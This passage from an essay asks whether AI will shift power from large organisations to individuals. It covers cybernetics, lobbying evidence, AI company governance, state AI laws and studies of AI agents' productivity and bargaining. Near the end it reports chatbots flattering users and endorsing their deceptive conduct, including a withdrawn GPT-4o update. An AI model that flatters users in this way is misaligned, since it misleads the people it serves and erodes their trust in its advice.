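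Firms can use cheap bargaining too. Suppose the night deliveries need the consent of a majority of residents. The firm could have its agents approach residents one at a time and pay 101 of them $51 each. It would spend $5,151 and keep $849, while the other 99 residents would lose $4,950 in total. Before AI, negotiating with so many people separately might have cost more than it was worth. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) makes the same point about suppliers that are too small for a company to negotiate with individually, and warns that an agent's mistakes would spread across all those deals.

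Krier's health insurance example also shows how the insurer could benefit. The insurer's agent would study a customer's eating habits and offer a lower premium if the customer's AI discouraged sugary food. The customer may refuse, but if most people accept, the insurer may come to treat refusal as a sign of bad habits.

AI agents are not yet reliable at this work. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tested agents that bargained and wrote contracts for self-interested parties, and found that they did poorly when the parties' positions were asymmetric, as they usually are when an individual deals with a large organisation.

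Krier does not think that bargaining can replace the state. Courts would still have to enforce the agreements, and nobody can bargain with a terrorist who intends to release a pathogen. He wants the law to set the outer limits on what an agent may do. Within those limits, companies would set their own terms and users would direct their agents as they liked. This partly reconciles Hillis's two aims, since the law would protect other people from each user's AI. His proposal relies on users being able to switch easily from a disloyal agent to a better one, which may be hard once an agent has spent years learning about them.

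### What the extension scenario needs

For AI to shift power from organisations to individuals, most of the following would have to be true:

1. A personal AI acts for its user, even when the company that runs it would gain from something else.
2. Ordinary people can afford AI that is good enough to deal with the systems organisations use.
3. AI helps individuals more than it helps the organisations they face, at least in the disputes and decisions where individuals now lose out.
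4. People have rights, votes or bargaining power that better advice can help them to use, and a state that will enforce the results.
5. Companies, courts and public offices are willing to deal with people's AI agents.
6. People can act together without too many of them leaving the cost to others.
7. Users go on choosing their own goals and can tell when their AI has served them badly.
8. States can stop the few people who would use the same capacity to do catastrophic harm.

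## Can people steer a large organisation?

Good advice about a vote or a legal right does little good if organisations do not respond to votes and rights. In his 2019 talk, Hillis gave a theoretical reason to fear that they cannot respond as people wish. He cited Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he took to mean that a controller needs as many states as the thing it controls. A company with 100,000 employees can be in far more states than one person can keep track of, so he concluded that no individual controls it, not even the person who runs it.

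### Ashby's law

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, studied regulators, which try to hold some result steady while disturbances push it off course. Suppose that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Suppose a chief executive has 3 possible responses to 12 possible disturbances, such as a strike or a lawsuit, and that using the same response for two different disturbances always leads to different outcomes. Each response can then produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so her 3 responses can produce it for at most 3. The 12 disturbances will therefore lead to at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different outcomes, however she responds. To guarantee a single outcome, she would need 12 responses.

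Cyberneticians usually write the law with logarithms, so that the division becomes a subtraction. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* also allows for buffering, which absorbs some disturbances before anyone has to respond, as a company's cash reserve absorbs a bad month. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the full version as

*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*

where *V* is variety, *E* the outcomes, *D* the disturbances, *R* the responses and *K* the buffering. In the example, with logarithms to base 2 and no buffering, the right-hand side is 3.58 − 1.58 = 2, which is the logarithm of 4.

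Hillis's version is much stricter than Ashby's law, which compares responses only with disturbances that affect the outcome being controlled. A thermostat has only two states, on and off, but it keeps a room comfortable even though the air in the room can be in an astronomical number of states. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment just by increasing or decreasing its random movement.

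People who want to steer an organisation may also care about only a few outcomes. In 1990 the US Congress capped power stations' sulphur dioxide emissions to reduce acid rain. It required monitors in the chimneys and let companies choose between cleaning their smoke, burning different coal and buying permits from each other, so it did not have to learn how to run a power station. By 2020 emissions had fallen by more than 90%, partly because of cheap natural gas and later rules.

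Controllers can delegate too. Ten managers with three responses each have 59,049 (3¹⁰) possible combinations of responses between them, and their chief executive doesn't need to know which one they choose if she can judge the results. The managers have interests of their own, so she has to be able to replace those who serve her badly. That is a real difficulty, but it comes from delegation rather than from Ashby's law. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls attempts to apply the law to institutions and whole nations "more art than science".

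Hillis suggested that organisations treat people's attempts to influence them as noise. On this view, the organisation is the regulator and its reformers are the disturbances, so Ashby's law favours whichever side has more responses. A thermostat works partly because the air does not try to evade it, whereas a company that wants to avoid a rule can try many ways round it. The agency enforcing the rule may have the staff to block only a few.

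Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and run cleanly only during it. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The deception lasted for years, until a small team from West Virginia University put measuring equipment in a few cars and drove them around. The company admitted the fraud in 2015, and it has since cost more than €30 billion. Volkswagen had around 600,000 employees, but a handful of outsiders could correct it because they measured emissions on the road and a government was willing to act on the results.

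So the law does not show that organisations are beyond control. How much people influence them is an empirical question, and the best evidence is about the American state.

### Who gets what they want from government

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used 1,779 survey questions about possible changes in US policy between 1981 and 2002. They checked whether the government made each change within four years, then estimated how much the result depended on the views of middle-income people, rich people and organised interest groups.

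The views of middle-income Americans made almost no difference once the views of the rich and of interest groups were accounted for. A policy change that one in five rich people favoured had an 18% chance of adoption, and one that four in five favoured had a 45% chance. Business groups had nearly twice as much influence as groups with a mass membership, such as trade unions. This last result is the most relevant to Hillis's concern, which was about organisations rather than rich individuals.

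But the rich and the middle class usually want the same things. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalysed the same data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 policies, or 89.6%. On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle class 87 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rich did have some advantage, since policies only they favoured passed 37% of the time, against 26% for those only the middle class favoured. The poor did worse than either group, mainly because the other two groups blocked what they wanted.

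Gilens and Page measured how much support a policy had in each group, while Branham and colleagues looked only at which side had a majority. Where both groups favour a policy, it is about ten percentage points more likely to pass if the rich favour it more strongly. Only the first method captures this difference. The two groups' views are also so closely correlated (0.94) that it is hard to separate their effects. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, argues that even where the groups' levels of support differ, policy ends up about where it would if politicians listened only to the middle class.

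This is good news about what people get, but it is much weaker evidence that they have control, because people can get what they want without influencing the decision. If middle-income Americans do well because the rich and the politicians mostly agree with them, they could lose out as soon as those interests diverge. People fear that this divergence will happen if organisations stop needing human labour.

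Both sides' data end in 2002 and cover questions pollsters thought worth asking. Few pollsters ask about the details of a bill, where Hillis thinks corporations have their greatest advantage.

### What lobbying buys

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, collected all the federal energy legislation of the 110th Congress (2007–2008), along with the energy industry's lobbying. She then modelled how much companies on different sides of a policy choose to spend, given that the others are making the same choice. Lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy became law, which an LSE summary of her research puts at a 0.05% greater chance. Yet the average return on lobbying spending was more than 130%.

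Both results can be true because the stakes are large. Suppose a tax break is worth $500 million to a company, and $100,000 of lobbying raises its chance of passing by 0.05 percentage points. The lobbying brings in $250,000 on average, a return of 150%. Split among American households, the tax break costs each about $4, so they have little financial reason to read the bill.

Kang (2015) points out that the estimate may be too low, because lobbyists may also influence which policies reach Congress, and their presence in Washington may keep others off the agenda. A study of existing bills cannot count those that were never written. Still, the evidence is consistent with companies profiting from repeatedly pushing policy slightly in their favour. That is far from running the government, though many small pushes in the same direction could add up.

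Hillis went much further in his talk, saying of taxing corporations that "that window has passed" and that we now live in a world controlled by their emergent goals. But governments could still tax corporations, though companies were still resisting. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a global minimum tax of 15%, and in 2022 Congress introduced a 15% minimum tax on companies with average profits above $1 billion a year. The American government later won an exemption for its own companies from much of the global minimum.

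### Building rules into corporations

Hillis was sometimes less gloomy. He proposed first building something like the laws of robotics into corporations, which he thought would be easier than building them into machines. Anything people learned might then help with the machines.

The proposal has considerable merit because a corporation acts slowly enough for courts to intervene, keeps records that investigators can demand, and consists of people who can refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. Corporations also already exist, so we can test rules on them. But some of these advantages would not carry over to a machine superintelligence. A law against fraud works partly because employees fear prison, and we could learn a lot about using that fear without learning how to control a system that doesn't have it.

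Companies that build AI are the natural place to try his idea. Two of the largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, adopted unusual rules because their founders did not trust ordinary corporate incentives with this technology.

### OpenAI's board and its staff

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. When it set up a business to raise money, it capped investors' profits and left the charity's board in charge, with a duty to humanity instead of to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

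OpenAI's board had the legal right to remove Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company, had offered them jobs. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman was back within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board.

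In this case the staff steered the organisation, although the rules had put the board in charge. The staff won because OpenAI could not operate without them. A threat to leave would be less effective at a company whose AI does most of its research. The episode is not a clean test of whether a board can put safety ahead of profit, because the directors never clearly explained to the public what Altman had done. It does show that the power to dismiss someone may be useless if everyone the organisation depends on will leave too.

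Six months later, outsiders had more success with a smaller demand. The news site Vox reported that OpenAI's departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the practice within days and released most former staff from their agreements not to criticise it. Publicity worked because the rule was embarrassing and OpenAI gave up little by dropping it.

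State attorneys general then changed a plan with more money at stake. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to let its business run itself, with the charity as a shareholder. The plan had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. After talks with them and a public campaign against the plan, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would stay in control. Under the October restructuring, the charity owns about 26% of the business and appoints its directors, and a safety committee can stop the release of a model.

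The attorneys general won real concessions, but investors' profits are no longer capped. At first, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the charity and the company, so the charity's directors were largely supervising themselves. Outsiders can't tell whether the safety committee would stop a profitable release until it has to decide on one.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic put an outside trust above its board. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic) describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and weigh the public's interests alongside those of shareholders. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) records that the trust would first choose one of five directors, then two, and eventually three, and would have advance notice of certain important decisions.

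The trust now has the right to choose four of Anthropic's seven directors, but it can lose that majority without any change to the rules. In October, loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on LessWrong, that one of the four board seats the trust fills was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie. The agreement that governs the trust is also not public.

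In November 2026 the company went on to the stock market. Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share for 980 million shares, which comes to about $81 billion. The usual worry about such a sale is that new shareholders will demand profits at the expense of everything else, but these shareholders can demand very little:

| Who | What they hold | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | One special share | Four of the seven directors |
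| The seven co-founders, as a group | One special share with 50.1% of the general vote | The other three directors, and most questions put to shareholders |
| Holders of ordinary shares, including the public | 49.9% of the general vote | Little, unless the founders are deadlocked |
| Partners such as Amazon and Google | Shares with no general vote | Nothing by voting, but some have contracts that give them other rights |

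*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share of the vote follows the way the public voted. That share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the group for 90 days. Two of the largest owners, Amazon with 14.6% of the company and Google with 13.4%, have no general vote, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

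This protects Anthropic from shareholders who might push it towards profit, but it also means few people could correct the founders if they were wrong. The trust is the main check on them, though an indirect one. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff overruled their board by threatening to resign, and Anthropic's design includes a similar power. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its members include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of a global health charity.

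Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis explains that Twitter's directors could hardly refuse an offer as high as Elon Musk's, even if they thought he was the wrong owner, because they owed their shareholders the best price. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other factors.

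They are allowed to do so, but face little pressure to. In Delaware, where both companies are registered, only shareholders with large enough holdings, and not the public whose benefit is at stake, can sue directors for failing to strike the balance. In the same Associated Press report, republished by ABC News, Cornell professor Sarah Kreps says the real test will come when the public benefit is costly. Anthropic's trust has never publicly overruled the founders on such a question. That could mean that the founders behave well because the trust exists, that they would have behaved well anyway, or that the trust would not act if they behaved badly.

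### What the states require

A company's rules for itself last only as long as the people who can change them want to keep them. Legislators can make rules that are harder to escape, but companies influence those too. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm, submit to yearly audits and be able to shut their models down. Much of the industry lobbied against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it regulated models by their size instead of by how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that relies mainly on disclosure.

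SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, protect employees who raise concerns, and publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Most of the leading companies already had such frameworks, so the main change is that the state can now fine a company for breaking its own. But the company still writes the framework, and it can rewrite a promise that has become inconvenient as long as it explains why.

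Two more laws take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A fine that small will not deter such a company by itself. The law will have more effect if a violation also alarms customers, gives investors grounds to sue or persuades legislators to pass a stricter law.

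Illinois has gone furthest, with a law that *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. The audits that Newsom vetoed in California will therefore happen in Illinois, so lobbying delayed this rule by a few years but did not prevent it.

How useful an audit is depends on what the auditors may examine and who can dismiss them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning tens of millions of dollars a year from it, and both firms collapsed after Enron's fraud came out. The researchers who caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests did not work for the company and could choose their own tests.

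## Does AI add more to individuals or to organisations?

AI can help the public understand an audit of a large company, but it can also help the company prepare what the auditors read. If AI makes a patient ten times better at disputing an insurer's decision and the insurer ten times better at defending it, the insurer is as far ahead as before. Hillis hoped for a change in the balance of power, which requires individuals to gain more from AI than the organisations they deal with.

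### What extra spending buys

Suppose that what people or organisations can do with AI depends on how much they spend on it, *S*, in this way:

capacity = *k* × *S*ᵃ

Here *k* is the quality of the technology. Better models raise *k* for everyone, which makes everyone more capable but leaves their relative positions unchanged. An organisation that spends 10,000 times as much as a person is 10,000ᵃ times as capable, which is 100 times if *a* is 0.5 but only about 2.5 times if *a* is 0.1. The formula is just an illustration, since *a* surely differs between kinds of work, but it shows why the balance of power depends so much on the returns to extra spending.

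Comparing total spending can also be misleading. A large insurer may spend 10,000 times as much on AI as one patient does, but if it spreads that evenly over 10,000 disputes, it spends no more on hers than she does. Its advantage comes from work it can reuse across disputes, such as a legal argument that defeats a whole class of claims.

The benefit of making more attempts with AI depends heavily on whether someone can check the results easily. Suppose an AI has a one in ten chance of solving a problem each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. Fifty attempts have a 99.5% chance of including a success. If the problem is a cipher, the user can recognise the right answer because it is readable text, so an organisation that can make half a million attempts has almost no advantage. But if the task is to design a good advertisement, somebody has to look through all fifty attempts to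 find one.

The extra money matters much more on harder problems. If each attempt has a one in a million chance of success, fifty attempts will almost certainly fail, but half a million have a 39% chance of producing at least one success. As models improve, individuals can solve more problems, while organisations keep their advantage on problems that have only just become possible to solve.

Users can also pay for more speed. According to Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's most capable generally available model has a fast mode that costs twice as much and works up to 2.5 times as fast.

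### What one person can do

The best evidence that AI can stand in for a colleague comes from an experiment at Procter & Gamble, a household goods company. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) asked the company's professionals to develop ideas for new products, randomly assigning them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from the commercial side and one from research and development.

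Compared with the ideas of people working alone without AI, those of pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, those of individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher, and those of pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. So AI reduced the advantage of having a partner from 0.24 to 0.02. AI also seemed to supply the partner's expertise. Without it, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared with AI. Pairs with AI were still the most likely to produce ideas in the top tenth. The published version of *The Cybernetic Teammate*, with 791 participants, again found that individuals with AI matched teams without it.

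However, a pair is very different from an organisation, and everyone in the experiment worked for a company, which could use the result to develop the same number of products with fewer people. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), AI was a better substitute for some skills than for others. People who made advertisements with an AI partner produced more per person and wrote better text than pairs of people did, but the human pairs made better images.

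People who work for themselves are a better test of Hillis's hope. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave randomly selected small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average, it made no difference to business performance. Owners who were already doing well improved their results by 15% or more, but those who were struggling did almost 10% worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. This fits Engelbart's view that a tool's value depends on its user's methods and training. The adviser ran on GPT-4, and a current model would probably give better advice, but owners would still have to decide what to ask and whether the answer suited their business.

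The most impressive project by one person is the rewriting of Bun, a set of tools for JavaScript programmers. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how he moved the program to the Rust programming language in 11 days by supervising AI agents that wrote the code. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes his estimate that a small team would have needed a year to rewrite its 535,496 lines by hand. He ran the agents much as a manager runs a department. Willison (2026), a software developer, singles out the trial runs and the adversarial review, in which agents look for faults in the work.

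But Sumner worked at Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025, and for much of the project he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that the company had not yet released. He had also worked on Bun for five years, and he could test the new program against the old one. The rewrite shows that one person can now direct work that used to need a team, but in this case an organisation supplied the AI.

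Amateur codebreakers managed without that kind of help. *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (AFP, October 2026) reports that people using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of historical ciphers that autumn. Carter Church, an engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. Ciphers suit individuals well because a solution is easy to recognise and the people who wrote them can no longer make them harder. An insurer, by contrast, can change its policy wording when too many patients start to win.

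If AI were making organisations less necessary, which Coase's theory allows but does not predict, we might expect more people to start businesses alone. Carta, which keeps ownership records for startups, found that 36% of new American startups had a single founder in the first half of 2025, up from 24% in 2019. But some of those founders will have hired staff soon afterwards. Americans also filed about 5.4 million applications to start businesses in 2021, up from about 3.5 million in 2019, and the number changed little over the next three years. Most of the increase therefore came before ChatGPT, and the pandemic explains it better than AI does. Neither set of figures shows that one-person firms are taking business from large ones.

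### Whole jobs

Most of these people used AI for part of a job and did the rest themselves. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could do whole jobs, using 240 real projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects included product designs, animations, architectural drawings and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers gave AI agents the same instructions and files, and human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's.

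In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. It earned only 1.2% of the available money ($1,720 of $143,991) because it succeeded mainly on cheap projects. Many of the agents' failures were elementary. About 46% of their submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes, and some drawings of a house showed a different building from each angle.

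By November 2026 Anthropic was reporting a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, more than twice that of the previous version, Fable 5.1 (17.9%), and about twice that of GPT-6 Astra (20.8%). An individual can now ask an AI for design or analysis and have a fair chance of getting professional-quality work.

The best agent still fails on almost three projects in five. This is a bigger problem for individuals than for companies, because a company can ask its own designer to correct a bad drawing, while someone who hires freelancers because they can't draw may not notice what is wrong with it. The problem gets worse when a job has several parts. If it takes three such projects and success on each is independent, all three will be acceptable only 7% of the time.

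The index leaves out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, so a perfect score would not mean that AI could do everything a freelancer does. It also measures how well AI can replace self-employed people. When an agent completes a project, the client saves money and a freelancer loses a customer, so AI can help people as buyers and hurt them as workers.

### What organisations gain

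Companies can use AI to collect what their best employees know. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support staff whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies based on what had worked in earlier conversations. With it, staff resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced workers improved most, while the best ones gained only a little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant narrowed the gap in performance partly by giving everyone the best workers' methods, which the company keeps when those workers leave.

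Large firms may also gain more than small ones. Tania Babina and colleagues found in a 2024 study that American firms that invested more in AI during the 2010s grew faster, and that the growth was concentrated among firms that were already large. But a firm that wanted AI then usually had to hire specialists and train a model on its own data. Small firms can now rent the same model as large ones, so the pattern may not last.

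AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own products. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts its median researcher's use at $2,400 a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use as much as $23,000 a day. Over 21 working days, $2,400 a day comes to about $50,000 a month, or 2,500 times what someone with a $20 subscription pays. In the formula, that would make the researcher 50 times as capable if *a* is 0.5, and about 2.2 times as capable if *a* is 0.1. (The real gap is probably smaller, since OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models and subscribers may get more than $20 worth of use.)

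The researchers get a lot of work for this money, though the quality is uneven. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so part of the improvement could come from choosing tasks better.

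Completing more tasks does not necessarily mean faster progress. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is the best outside attempt to measure AI's effect on progress. Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, computing and staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace by roughly 80%.

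The estimate is very uncertain. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot properly check the conclusion.

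These figures suggest that *a* is low for AI research. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures how fast OpenAI researchers' use has been growing. If a laboratory's use of AI grew a hundredfold while its pace of research doubled, *a* would be about 0.15. This is a rough guide, because METR studied a different company and models improved over the same period.

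One reason for low returns is that AI speeds up some parts of research more than others. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. If that other work originally took half of the researchers' time, output can at most double, by Amdahl's law. Kwa adds that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. A commenter on his post says that AI lets people test more product ideas for less money, but they find good ones about as often as before.

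On the other hand, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This is compatible with a low *a* as long as spending rises fast enough. If *a* is 0.15 and AI use doubles every month for a year, research will be about three and a half times as fast. But the median OpenAI researcher would then be using almost $10 million of AI a day, so the doubling couldn't continue for long.

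Even a small advantage matters in research because progress accumulates. A laboratory that works at twice the old pace for a year makes two years' progress and starts the next year from there. The public gets much of the benefit because companies sell the models they build. Anthropic, for example, offers Fable 5.2 to individual subscribers as well as businesses, at list prices a fifth lower than the previous version's. But the public may have to wait for new models, and the wait matters more when progress is faster. If research runs at double speed, a model six months behind the laboratory's best is a year behind by the old standard.

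Some AI abilities are unavailable to most individuals. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 passes many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, because the answers could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Security teams and life scientists can apply for fuller access. This precaution is sensible, but it means some of the most powerful uses of AI go mainly to established organisations.

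### When one side has the better agent

When two sides haggle over a price, each gains only what the other loses, so a small difference between two good agents can still matter. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI agents bargain over cars, electronics and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale price and the buyer's agent had a budget. The researchers first gave both sides DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, and then gave one side a weaker model.

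Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1–2% more. Sellers with a weaker agent received about 9.5% less on average, and 14% less in the worst case. This seems fairly reassuring for individuals, who usually buy from companies rather than sell to them. On a $30,000 car, 2% is $600. But people also sell their homes and, more importantly, their labour. Zhu and colleagues did not test job negotiations, so we don't know whether a job applicant with a weaker agent would lose as much as these sellers did. The comparison used only 39 cases, and the average price was more than $1.4 million, so houses influenced the results far more than electronics did.

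Some of the weaker agents made serious mistakes. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded the buyer's budget in 12% of its deals. Other agents told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the retail price. Larger models in the same family bargained better than smaller ones, so people who rely on a small model running on their phone could be at a disadvantage.

The best models now make few such mistakes. In tests from August 2026, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that flagship models had no failed negotiations and fell 1.1 percentage points short of the most the two sides could gain together, compared with 4.6 points across all the models. But an efficient deal can still give one side most of the gain, as may happen when an insurer has more information and time than the patient.

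### What is spreading and what is concentrating

Expert knowledge is spreading, and so is the ability to do skilled work whose results the user can check. The Procter & Gamble experiment is good evidence for the first and the ciphers for the second. People can also direct much larger projects than before if they know the subject well and can pay for the computing.

Organisations are gaining an advantage over individuals in work that needs a lot of computing or whose results they can reuse many times. For example, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand other agents. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens, which are fragments of words. If a thousand agents each wrote 100,000 tokens to find the best defence of one clause in an insurance policy, their output would cost $4,000. An insurer that used the result in ten thousand disputes would pay 40 cents per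 dispute, while a patient with one dispute would pay the full $4,000.

Hillis's main example is following every relevant bill through Congress, and individuals can now do part of this with AI. Members introduce about 16,000 bills in each two-year Congress. If the bills averaged 10,000 words, or about 13,000 tokens, Fable 5.2 could read them all for less than $1,700 at its price of $8 per million input tokens. Summaries and amendments would increase the cost, but a cheaper model would reduce it. Corporations have therefore lost much of their advantage in knowing what is in the bills, though they still have the lobbyists and money to influence them. Few households would spend $1,700 on this, but a campaign group or a local newspaper might.

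## Whose interests does a personal AI serve?

A campaign group that uses AI to read every bill in Congress relies on the company that runs the AI, and the big AI companies lobby Congress themselves. Most people also depend on a large corporation for their AI, the kind of organisation that Hillis hoped AI would help them stand up to. A house seller would worry if she learned that the buyer was also paying her estate agent, and the user of a free chatbot has similar reason to ask who pays for it.

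A rented AI can give its user more power only if she has access to a good model, the model is loyal to her, and other organisations are willing to deal with it. These are three of the conditions for the extension scenario.

### Getting and keeping a good model

Price is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Meta's low-cost Muse Ember scores 36 on Artificial Analysis's index of AI ability, compared with 44 for Meta's Muse Wonder, but costs about a fiftieth as much per task (*Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...*, November 2026). Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which individuals can use by subscription, scores 65.

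Users have much less say over whether they can keep a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare (October 2026) describes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, so people who relied on them went without them for nearly three weeks. An executive order that month also called for a voluntary scheme to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. There may be good safety reasons for both measures, but they mean that a state can withdraw the best models its citizens rely on at short notice, and can examine new ones before the public can use them.

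Companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. In December 2026 Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in mathematics. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, but these models are weaker. Amazon released one called Ergo on 1 December 2026. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Ergo fails more than twice as often, but a user who can tell whether a program works could try again. If the attempts were independent, at least one of two would succeed 88% of the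 time, for a fifth of the price of Opus, but in practice a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard tasks.

The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed ones. China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October, but they would exempt technology already public through open-source releases, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026). People can therefore keep the models they have, but a few companies and governments will decide whether they get better ones.

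### Flattery and advertising

Loyalty is harder to judge than access, because a user sees the advice but not the company's reasons for shaping it. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of the chatbots' answers, and people like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it, because the model had begun to praise bad ideas. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

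Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models in 2025 and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model fits these results well because approval is much easier to measure than the quality of advice. A loyal adviser would sometimes have to tell the patient that her appeal against the insurer is hopeless, and she might rate that answer poorly.

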